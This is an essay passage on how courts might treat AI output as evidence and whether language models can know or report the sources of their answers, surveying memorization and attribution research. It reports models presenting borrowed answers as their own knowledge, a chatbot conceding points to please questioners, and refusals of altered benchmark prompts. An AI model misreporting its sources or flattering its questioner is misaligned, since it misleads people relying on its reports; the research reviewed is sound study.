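The presumption in favour of an expert was a compromise. Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case, while others thought that independent tests showing a low error rate could be enough, or that a future system might validate itself. The committee's draft note says the requirements will ordinarily be impossible to meet without an expert, but it allows that convincing validation studies could be enough. It also tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the other side can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge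 should usually exclude the result, although an expert might overcome this by describing how the system was trained and proving that it rarely errs.

The most useful question in the note may be whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. Evidence that the assistant usually quotes adult doses correctly would be weak support for a dose it quoted for a newborn.

The redraft also has weaknesses. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which could include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. The rule also covers only conclusions that would require an expert if a person stated them. The assistant's claim about the usual dose would probably be covered, but its claim that the patient's file gives a weight of 70 kg would not, because reading a weight from a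 file doesn't require an expert.

The committee met again in Boston on October 15, 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the planned symposium was meant to evaluate whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes were needed. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, where a lawyer from OpenAI said she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI-made images to exist in the future. Rule 707 is still not law. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, and Bellin writes that the rule "did not survive its public comment period". Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

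The companion rule would limit the value of firsthand knowledge. A witness who was in the room can now usually authenticate a recording by testifying that it shows what happened. Under the draft, a party who produced actual evidence that AI had fabricated the recording could force the other side to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, testimony from someone with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake may fool a person who was there.

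### Can a lawyer cross-examine a chatbot?

The reason Furman's report gives for not using the hearsay rule to deal with AI is that the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and "an AI process cannot be cross ...".

This argument is slightly odd. Courts exclude Priya's remark because nobody can cross-examine her about it through Tom. If the same is true of an AI system, that looks like a reason to exclude its output too. The committee's point is presumably practical. The hearsay rule pressures the parties to bring Priya to court, where lawyers can question her, but it can't have that effect if there is nobody to bring.

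The claim is clearly right about a facial recognition program that outputs a score. It is less clearly right about a chatbot, which can keep answering questions. A lawyer could ask the assistant in court why it recommended 15 mg per kg, whether it considered the patient's kidneys, and what it would say if the patient were a child.

Questioning the assistant would differ from cross-examining the nurse, who gave the dose herself and remembers something of that day. A new session with the assistant may use the same weights, but it has none of the original context unless someone saved it and supplies it again. If the company has since updated the model, the lawyer is questioning a different system. When the lawyer asks what the assistant meant by "the usual dose", it can only interpret its earlier words much as another reader would. It is hard to say whether its account of how it produced the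 answer is evidence of anything.

The oath would also mean little, since a court can't imprison a model for perjury. Leading questions, one of a cross-examiner's main tools, could mislead jurors. When an evasive witness concedes a point, jurors reasonably take the concession seriously because she was reluctant to make it. A chatbot may concede the same point only because its training rewarded agreeable answers, and it might then concede the opposite to the other side's lawyer.

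But a lawyer can also test a model in ways that would be impossible with a person, whose answer to one question would affect the next. She can put the original question to the model a thousand times in separate sessions and get independent answers. If 600 of them give 15 mg per kg and 400 give 10, the jury learns that the answer the nurse saw was close to a coin toss. She can also change a single detail, such as the patient's age or the order of the pages in his file, and see whether the dose changes as it should. These tests require the right version of the model, its settings and a record of the original conversation, which explains why the redraft's note covers what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

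So the committee's statement is too simple for chatbots, but conversation with them is a poor substitute for cross-examination, and repeated testing is better. Rule 806 already allows something similar when a judge admits hearsay from a declarant who never appears in court. The other side can attack her credibility, for instance by proving that she said something different on another occasion. The redraft's note suggests doing the same to an AI system, which can produce far more inconsistent statements than Priya could.

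### Should AI statements count as hearsay?

Bellin would widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. He points out that the rules already stop witnesses from repeating what other people told them, and he calls people "the most complex machines of all". Under his proposal, the officer couldn't report ChatGPT's opinion of who committed the crime unless an exception applied. The proposal would also cover ordinary factual claims that Rule 707 would not, such as the weight in the patient's file.

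A post on the Haub Advocacy blog argues that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. Courts admit excited utterances because shock leaves people no time to invent things, and the traditional reason for trusting dying declarations is that the speaker fears for their soul. Neither reason applies to an AI system. If no exception ever applied, Bellin's proposal would effectively ban AI output as evidence unless a party called an expert.

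Bellin, however, says his proposal would not make all AI statements inadmissible, and he considers the existing framework "surprisingly well-suited" to them. The most promising way to admit them is Rule 807, a residual exception for hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To decide whether a statement had such guarantees, a judge would presumably look at the AI system's error rate, its training data and any corroboration. She would then be asking nearly the same questions as under Rule 707, but she would start by assuming that the statement is inadmissible.

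Bellin's proposal would also require a definition of AI, which was one of commenters' concerns about Rule 707. A definition broad enough to cover every program that makes predictions might turn the tack in *Lizarraga-Tirado* into hearsay. The proposal is still attractive because it addresses the actual gap, that a witness can report a system's output to a jury without understanding anything about the system.

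### How English law draws the line

English law offers an alternative that doesn't require a definition of AI. In criminal trials, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 also limits hearsay to representations by a person, but section 129 adds a rule for machine-made representations whose accuracy depends on information that a person supplied, directly or indirectly. The court can't admit such a representation as evidence of a fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate.

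This works well for the assistant's calculation. The 1,050 mg depends on a weight that a staff member typed into the file, so whoever relies on the total must prove the weight. American courts would reach the same result less directly, by treating the typed weight as a human statement within the machine's output.

Section 129 is harder to apply to the assistant's statement of the usual dose. The assistant learned the dose from text that people wrote, so the statement's accuracy arguably depends on information that thousands of people supplied indirectly, and nobody could prove that all of it was accurate. A court might instead ask for proof only that the usual dose is 15 mg per kg, but a party who can prove that no longer needs the assistant's statement.

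The rules are more relaxed in English civil trials, where the Civil Evidence Act 1995 stopped courts from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay and left judges to decide how much weight to give it. The Act defines a statement as any representation of fact or opinion, "however made", so it doesn't clearly exclude machine output. English civil cases rarely have juries, which makes this approach less risky than it would be in the United States.

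England's experience also shows the danger of trusting machines by default. For years, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors used data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, to convict hundreds of local branch managers of theft and false accounting. The software had faults that could make money appear to be missing. Many managers denied taking it, but they had no access to the records that would have shown what was wrong with the system.

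## What would count as firsthand knowledge for a language model?

A language model comes closest to firsthand knowledge when it works something out or checks it while answering, and is furthest from it when it repeats something from its training text. Most of its claims mix the two. The same source can also support one claim firsthand and another secondhand. When Priya told Tom, the porter, that the pump alarm was sounding, he knew firsthand what she had said, but only secondhand that the alarm was sounding.

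### Reading, calculating and using tools

When the nurse's assistant answers from the patient's file, the file is in its context, and any word in it can affect the answer. This is the closest a model comes to looking at something. If she asks what weight the file gives, the assistant can answer without relying on anyone else's report. But the claim that the patient weighs 70 kg is secondhand, however carefully the assistant reads, because the file reports what someone else measured. If the assistant wrote "70 kg" three steps ago and now relies on that sentence, it hasn't observed the file a second time.

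Calculation has a stronger claim to be firsthand. David Owens's prover knows a theorem from the proof, and the assistant likewise doesn't need anyone to tell it that 15 times 70 is 1,050. A pupil who learned long division from a teacher still does her own sums, so the assistant's calculations aren't secondhand just because it learned arithmetic from text that people wrote. A deeper objection is that a mathematical function doesn't reason at all, in which case nothing a model calculates is firsthand. The nurse can leave that question open if she only wants to know whether the total depends on the weight and the rate in the right way. Her practical worry is that the assistant may have recalled the total instead of calculating it.

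Tools vary too much for a single answer:

| Tool | What it returns | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, or code the model wrote | a result that depends on the input and the program | doing a sum on a pocket calculator |
| Thermometer or camera | a reading of how things are now | checking a gauge |
| Drug-interaction database | entries that specialists wrote | opening a reference book |
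| Web search | pages by authors who may be unknown | asking around |

It seems most useful to classify a tool's result as firsthand or secondhand by whether a person's statement lies behind it. A sceptic could call every such result secondhand, because it reaches the model as text from other software and the model can't inspect the instrument. But a pilot flying through cloud depends on an altimeter in much the same way, and few people would call the altitude hearsay. If an assistant searches a drug interaction database and finds no entry for two drugs, it knows firsthand that the search found nothing, but any claim that the drugs are safe together is at best secondhand.

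### Hearsay from a crowd

The knowledge stored in a language model's weights resembles hearsay from many speakers whose names are lost, so no one can question them. Much of people's general knowledge also comes from sources they can't name, yet we still say they know the capital of Mongolia.

Training is also close to observation on one subject, how people write. For example, a model can learn that English speakers say "strong tea" but not "powerful tea" from the many sentences about tea in its training text, without reading anyone who points it out. A linguist who had read the same sentences would call them firsthand evidence. A model trained on pharmacists' writing might learn firsthand how they write about doses, but secondhand what the doses are.

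Researchers can sometimes recover candidates for the missing names if the training text is public. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) worked with nanochat, a family of small models trained on about 97 million web documents that anyone can search. For each of several thousand questions, they retrieved up to 100 documents and kept those containing the correct answer. A separate language model then judged whether the passage answered the question, since "Paris" might appear in a page about a song. They found support for 66.2% of a set of questions from Google searches and 70.9% of a set about Wikipedia passages. When one of the models was given the questions without support, and no documents to consult, it got only 0.8% and 1.5% right.

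Repetition helped the larger models, which were more than twice as accurate on answers that appeared in more than fifty documents as on answers that appeared in one to five. But the text in fifty documents may all come from one source, just as Carol and Bob might both have relied on Eve for what they told David about Alice. A model could find it easier to recall a misprinted dose that many websites copied than a correct one in a single handbook.

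Gu and colleagues also found that models draw on both memory and the text they are given. Supplying a passage that contained the answer raised one model's accuracy on the supported Google questions from 19.6% to 46.8%. Even with the right passage, models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in training. An answer that seems to come from a document may therefore depend partly on recall.

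Finding a document that contains an answer doesn't prove that the model learned it there. Stricter methods estimate how much less likely the model would be to give that answer if a particular document had counted for less in training. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey by Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), reports that this kind of tracing after the fact gives only probabilities. Developers can get more certain results by putting identifiable marks in the data before training, but that doesn't help with models already trained.

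### Is a conclusion drawn from testimony secondhand?

The 1,050 mg total combines a weight from the file with a rate from memory, so an error in either makes it wrong. If that dependence made the total secondhand, nearly everything a scientist concludes would be secondhand too. That standard would also misdescribe a detective who compares ten witnesses' accounts and works out that the butler had no time to reach the library, since none of the witnesses told her that or could defend it.

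A conditional statement separates the reasoning from the premises. "If the usual dose is 15 mg per kg and the patient weighs 70 kg, the dose is 1,050 mg" rests entirely on reasoning, and anyone who does the calculation knows it firsthand. Without the "if", the claim also relies on whoever supplied the weight and the rate. The conclusion is then firsthand in its reasoning and secondhand in its premises, and the proportions vary. Fabiola, the physicist who hears that *p* from one team and that *p* implies *q* from another, contributes very little when she concludes that *q*, while the detective contributes a great deal.

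Derivations also contain recalled pieces. Someone who multiplies 15 by 70 on paper probably remembers that 5 times 7 is 35, and a model may recall larger pieces, such as a standard formula or the outline of a solution. A model can also recall the conclusion first and then produce the steps, much as a pupil who has seen the answer key can write out convincing working for a sum she never did.

Some evidence suggests that a model can make a decision before it writes out its reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activity could detect a decision about using a tool before the written reasoning began. This is only indirect evidence about memorized conclusions, because the study examined choices of action, not answers to problems. Missing steps don't prove that a model recalled its answer, either. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not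 Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models sometimes solved school maths problems without writing any steps, which could mean that they calculated silently or had seen the problems in training.

### Changing the problem

Because written steps are unreliable evidence, researchers often change the problem and check whether the answer changes. A model that recalled the answer should keep giving it after a small edit that changes the problem's meaning, and may get a paraphrased version wrong. A model that worked the answer out should change it after the edit but not after a paraphrase. The nurse could try this by changing the weight in the file from 70 kg to 56 kg. An assistant that calculates the dose will give 840 mg, while one that recalled the total will still give 1,050 mg. The test won't show whether 15 mg per kg is correct, because a wrong rate would make both answers wrong.

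Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a score. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the answer is reversed. The score is:

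memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves, and consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a change. Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 80 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.5, so its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score suggests reasoning only if accuracy is high.

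Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Scores on the eight-person puzzles in the training set reached about 0.5, a sign of heavy memorization. But the same training generally made the models better at puzzles they hadn't seen, including ones with more or fewer people. As training continued, Llama3-8B memorized more puzzles, but it failed on changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. It also improved when every answer it trained on was at least partly wrong, which recall alone can't explain. Today's models are far stronger, but memorization and reasoning grew together in this study, which is still a good reason not to assume that more of one means less of the other.

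### What else can change the answer?

A model can get a changed problem wrong without having memorized the original. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, the models got almost everything wrong. These errors count as memorization in the score, but they may just come from the models' association of knights with honesty.

Changes to the text can also make a problem hard to read. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The strongest models mostly handled the changes, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Among models with public weights, accuracy fell by up to 54% on average. Some of those models had trouble with the altered text itself, which is different from having memorized the problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) likewise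 found that stronger models handled rewording well.

A model may reason better about familiar subject matter even if it hasn't memorized the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of every article with the same structure but invented names, dates and numbers. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower for the invented versions. Writing out reasoning steps raised accuracy but didn't remove the gap.

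If the models were recalling stored answers instead of reasoning, their wrong answers about an invented article should often match the answers for the real one. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions did. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall isn't the main cause of the drop. This is convincing for the invented articles but less so for the real ones. Replacing every name also removes the cues that might prompt recall, so a model could recall answers about the Apollo programme and still reason about an invented space programme. Accuracy was generally lowest when about half the details were invented, possibly because what the models remembered conflicted with what they read.

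A model can also pass a test without recalling the answer or reasoning properly. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) studied tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier models had kept much of their accuracy on such tests after researchers shuffled the words or removed all the nouns, which suggested memorization. But the paper found no link between a model's exposure to a test in training and its ability to withstand these changes. It attributes that ability to shortcuts in the tests, such as small grammatical words that hint at the answer. Its strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen.

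The nurse's test with the patient's weight avoids most of these problems, since the text stays readable and she can calculate the right answer for any weight. The model could still get one changed weight right by luck, so she should try several.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of recall or reasoning in a model's internal activity. A model represents a question as long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged these points for questions that need reasoning, such as arithmetic, and for questions that need recall, such as the capital of the United States. A question's position along the direction from one average to the other showed whether it needed reasoning or recall.

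The positions formed a gradient. The rank correlation between the positions and GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed was 0.840 in a Llama model and 0.752 in a Mistral model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Shifting the models' internal activity along the direction also improved their answers, which suggests the direction affects what they do.

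*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated part of this on a small model with 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction sorted 99.75% of them correctly, but a classifier using only the questions' vocabulary got 96%, so the direction may largely reflect what the questions are about. The direction also changed considerably in a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.453, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The new direction still separated the questions, but a detector built on the old one might not have worked.

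A larger problem is that the labels describe the kind of question, not how the model answered it. A trivia question can take some reasoning, and a famous maths problem may need only recall. Xie and colleagues came closer to testing how a model answers. They took puzzles of the same kind that Llama3-8B had solved and tried to predict from its internal activity which ones it would still solve if the puzzle were changed. Their classifier scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.63 for one that used only the text. The signal is weak, though it comes from a single older model.

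A signal that researchers can read may also have no effect on the model's reasoning. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on arithmetic puzzles and could tell from its internal activity whether its reasoning was correct. Pushing the activity in the "correct" direction didn't consistently improve the reasoning. That matters less to someone who only wants to use the signal for detection. None of these studies shows whether a model can use such signals to report its own sources.

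### Where did the Navier–Stokes method come from?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work.

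Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been using a smooth outside force to study the related Euler equations. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that almost nobody else was using this approach and that Buckmaster had put drafts of their work into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Buckmaster called the word "forced" in OpenAI's result "a bright red flag", but said he was not accusing anyone of anything and didn't know whether the company had used their data.

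The agents could have got the method in several ways:

- **From published work.** Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the AI used, according to Scientific American. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. The agents might have recalled such work from training or read it in the cached copy of the internet they could use.
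- **From their instructions.** OpenAI gave different groups of agents different official versions of the problem, including the ones that allow an outside force. It later passed useful ideas from one group to another.
- **From the unpublished drafts.** OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they released it. It first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company went further and called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.
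- **From their own reasoning.** The agents could have worked out much of the method themselves, perhaps starting from one of these sources.

The official problem includes versions with a force, so the word "forced" is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. OpenAI also argues that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's and that its Euler result involved no force. Similarities between the Navier–Stokes proof and the pair's work would prove little, because both efforts could have drawn on the same published papers. To trace the method's origin, an investigator would need the training data and the agents' messages, which number about 2.7 million on this problem alone. Without those, outsiders know about the origin only secondhand, from people with a stake in the answer.

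OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone can confirm that the theorem is true without trusting whoever found the proof. They still have to read the theorem's statement to see that it means what they think it means, and they rely on a program as they would on a calculator. The proof would be just as correct if every idea in it had come from Buckmaster's drafts.

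An agent may have recalled a proof method from someone's paper, but once the proof passes the check, the theorem no longer depends on that person's word. Similarly, someone might first believe that Joan is in Arkansas because Mary said so, and later believe it because of a postcard from Joan. Whether the agent recalled or derived the method greatly affects who deserves credit, but it hardly affects whether anyone is entitled to assert the theorem.

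The nurse can't get the same kind of guarantee for the usual dose. Lean could confirm that 15 times 70 is 1,050, but someone had to give the drug to patients to find out that 15 was the right number.

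## Can a model tell where its own answer came from?

In simple tests, language models usually give the expected reply when asked whether an answer came from a document or from memory. They do much worse in messier tests, and researchers know very little about whether a model can tell an answer it worked out from one it remembered. Suppose the nurse asks the assistant whether the 70 kg came from the patient's file. Its reply is a source report, which could be wrong even if the file does give 70 kg, so she would need to know what produces the report.

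### What answering leaves behind

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Context or Knowledge* by editing what a model stores while it answers. A model divides text into short pieces, called tokens, and processes each one in a series of stages, called layers. At each layer it calculates two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value. The key affects how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value contains the information passed on to them. The software keeps these lists in a **key-value cache** so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token.

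The cache holds more than a copy of the text, because the numbers stored for each token also depend on the tokens before it. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different numbers after a document about France than after one about snow. Researchers can therefore change what the model has stored for a question without changing the question's wording.

Afendulev and colleagues considered three ways a model might arrive at a source report:

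- It looks at the document again when someone asks about the source.
- It compares its answer with what it can recall. If it answered that the capital of France is Tokyo, it must have got that from the document.
- It uses a trace that answering the question left in the cache.

The experiment used 155 simple facts about things like capitals, chemical symbols and authors, with several one-sentence documents for each. Four models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, read a document, answered a question and then chose one word for the answer's source, either "context" for the document or "knowledge" for their own memory. Their instructions were to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their memory.

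| Document | Expected answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. In one experiment, after a model had read the Tokyo document and answered "Tokyo", they deleted the stored document or replaced it with the sentence about Canada, and left the stored question and answer alone. None of the four models changed any of its reports. The models could quote the new sentence about Canada, yet they still reported that "Tokyo" came from the document. In the reverse test, the researchers inserted a document that said Paris after a model had recalled "Paris". No model switched to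 crediting the document. Looking at the document again therefore can't fully explain how the models report their sources.

The researchers then took pairs of runs in which the model had answered "Paris" after different documents, and copied the stored question and answer from one run into the other. On all four models, every report then matched the run the copy came from. A model given only the sentence about snow now attributed "Paris" to the document. Copying between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing. Since the answer was "Paris" in both runs, comparing it with memory can't explain why the reports differed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the run the copy came from.

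On the two smaller models, they also looked for the part of the cache that mattered. They averaged the difference between the values stored after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one. This gave a direction *d* for each layer, which they used to edit the values for other kinds of facts:

new value = old value ± α × *d*

Adding *d* pushes the report towards "context" and subtracting it pushes towards "knowledge", and α sets how strongly. With α at 3, these changes reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, depending on the model and the document. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Weaker pushes were less reliable, and with α at 1, no more than 43% of reports changed in any condition.

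The direction also influenced the answers. When the researchers applied it while the models were still answering, and told them to prefer the opposite source, it switched 51% to 85% of answers, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Random changes switched about 4% or fewer, except in one condition, where they switched 24%. So the model's report of its source seems to draw on something connected with how it chooses a source.

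This is encouraging because it means a source report can depend on something that happened during answering. A report invented afterwards from the visible text would not have followed the transplant. But these percentages don't show how often source reports are right, because the researchers kept only runs in which the answer and the report already matched the table. Usually 92% to 100% of runs did, although for one model the figure was only 81% to 82% with irrelevant facts, mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers also used only one wording for the source question, and a model that had calculated its answer would have had no suitable word to choose.

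### Was the document used or just there?

The trace might record that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was available. Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments can't tell which. In the first row of the table, the document gives the answer as Paris, but the researchers had already checked that the model could answer "Paris" without help. They expected the model to report "context", and it did, but nobody knows which source it used. The same is true of the nurse's 70 kg, since an assistant could easily produce that number without the file.

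In three of the four models, transplanting only the stored question changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the stored answer changed at most 3%. Most of the trace was therefore in place before the model wrote any of its answer. This suggests that the trace records availability, meaning that the document matched the question. It isn't conclusive, because a model also starts to work out its answer while it processes the end of the prompt.

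In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave a small Llama model a document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked it for the capital of Uganda. They told it to cite the document only for information it had taken from there. They then compared these runs with runs on an irrelevant document and copied internal activity between them. The decision to cite depended heavily on a match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activity at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs.

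The researchers had expected the model's internal representation of the answer to be central, but it wasn't among the most decisive parts. They conclude that a model may produce an answer and decide to cite a document through separate, parallel processes. A citation can then be correct, because the document supports the claim, but unfaithful, because the model recalled the claim from training. If the assistant tells the nurse "the file gives 70 kg", that may be a citation of this kind.

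### What if the document had been missing?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, count a piece of information as influential only if the model gives a different answer without it. This definition avoids the question of what happens inside the model. In their main test, a user suggests an answer to a trivia question, and the model answers once with the suggestion and four times without it. The suggestion counts as influential if the model adopts it but gives the same answer at most once in the other four attempts. It doesn't count as influential if the model gives that answer at least three times without it. The researchers exclude cases with exactly two.

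Under this definition, the document naming Paris has no influence, because the models would have answered "Paris" anyway. Afendulev and colleagues expect a model to report "context" in this case, but Zhou and colleagues would count that report as a false attribution.

The nurse needs to know whether the assistant would use a corrected weight if someone changed the file, and neither definition quite captures this. Suppose the file lists 70 kg, and the assistant would guess 70 kg without the file but use 56 kg if the file listed that instead. Removing the file doesn't change the answer, so by Zhou and colleagues' test the file has no influence on it. Replacing the number would show that the assistant does respond to what's in the file.

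The removal test still shows something that the cache experiments couldn't, which is how often source reports are accurate when nobody has selected the runs for expected reports. Zhou and colleagues told eleven leading models to end each answer by naming the information it depended on, or "none". They scored the models like this:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

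A model that always credits the user, never does so, or decides at random scores 0.5. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited the user in only 1% to 31% of the cases in which the suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases in which the suggestion made no difference, so it was right in only 35% of those. Its score is therefore about ½ × (0.71 + 0.35) = 0.53, barely better than chance. GPT-5.5 credited the user in 55% and 23% of the two kinds of cases, respectively, and scored 0.66.

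These results don't contradict the cache experiments, because the tasks were different and a model may store information about its source that doesn't reach its final answer. Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller models to scores between 0.85 and 0.90, so a low score doesn't mean that a model can't learn to report its sources accurately. They also examined 50 cases in which one of the trained models still failed to credit an influence. In 32 of them, the model presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

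*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after the answer. If the explanation omits the real cause of the answer, that computation may never have drawn on the cause, or it may have drawn on it without naming it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases.

### Can an observer read the source instead?

Researchers may be able to find the source of an answer in a model's internal activity even if the model reports it badly. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to do this. They first had to collect answers whose source they knew, and they built a dataset called AttriWiki in three steps:

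1. They chose a name from a Wikipedia passage and used three differently worded prompts to check whether the model could supply it without the passage.
2. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it.
3. They recorded the model's internal activity as it completed a sentence with the name, and trained a probe to tell recalled names from read ones.

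The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result. A simple probe was also right at least 92% of the time on two other sets of questions, one that models had to answer from a passage and one they had to answer from memory.

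In the training examples, the names the model had to recall were all familiar to it and the names it had to read were all unfamiliar, so a probe might detect familiarity rather than recall. To check this, Brink and colleagues tested questions that the models could answer from either memory or a passage. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as coming from the passage, which it wouldn't have done if it detected only familiarity. The researchers take this to mean that the models mostly used the passage rather than memory. But nobody knows the true source of these answers, so the probe may have detected that a helpful passage was available. The same uncertainty applies to the cache.

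Two other tests checked whether unrelated passages could mislead the probe. When a passage had nothing to do with the question, the probe still classified 92% of answers as recalled, so it doesn't just react to the presence of a document. But probes can apparently be misled when an unrelated passage happens to contain the correct answer. In that test, a simple probe's accuracy fell to about 72%, and a more complex one did little better than guessing.

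Answers from the wrong source were more often false. Errors were up to about 70% more common when a model could have answered from memory but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when the answer was only in the passage but the probe indicated recall. This is a correlation, and difficult questions could lead a model both to use the wrong source and to answer incorrectly. Many answers from the right source were also wrong, as would happen if the assistant copied an outdated weight from the file.

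AttriWiki provides no direct evidence about derived claims, because every answer is a name that the model either recalls or copies. A number the model had calculated would fit neither category, but a probe with only those two options would still classify it as one or the other.

The hardest case for any such method is a document that was in the model's training data. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which were probably in the training data, with passages from after January 2018, which they treated as unseen. They measured how much each passage changed the internal activity of nine models. Classifiers that used these changes scored 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing, while methods based on how predictable the text was scored no more than 0.60. The signal remained when the passages covered similar topics, but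 it collapsed on another benchmark.

Even when the signal works, it shows only that a model has probably seen a passage before, not that the model is now answering from memory. A pharmacist who read a handbook years ago may still look up today's dose in it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a foundation for detecting sources, not a way to certify the source of a particular answer.

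### Whose word was it?

In a long conversation, a model may also need to distinguish claims it introduced itself from claims it got from the user. For example, an assistant might guess that a patient weighs 70 kg and, twenty messages later, treat the figure as something the nurse using it had reported.

Ranjan and colleagues tested this ability in six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, with a task psychologists use to study source monitoring in people. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair or received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to say whether it had made up the second word or been given it.

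When the question followed within the same trial, all six models recognised their own words 100% of the time, which was easy because the word had only just appeared. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about 48% to 100%. Errors often occurred because the model had written a different word instead of copying the supplied one, which the smallest Gemma model did in 63% of trials in one version of the task. If a model has replaced the supplied word with one of its own, it isn't clear that "I made it up" is wrong.

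The results changed when the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about sources. On average, they correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied words. A preference for answering "supplied" could produce this gap even if they remembered both kinds of words equally well, since a model that always gave that answer would get all of the supplied words right and none of its own. Some models came close to this. Without feedback, one Gemma model misidentified all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. The average of the two accuracy figures is 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A measure that corrects for a preference for one answer showed that, without feedback, most of the models could hardly tell the sources apart. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 was a clear exception.

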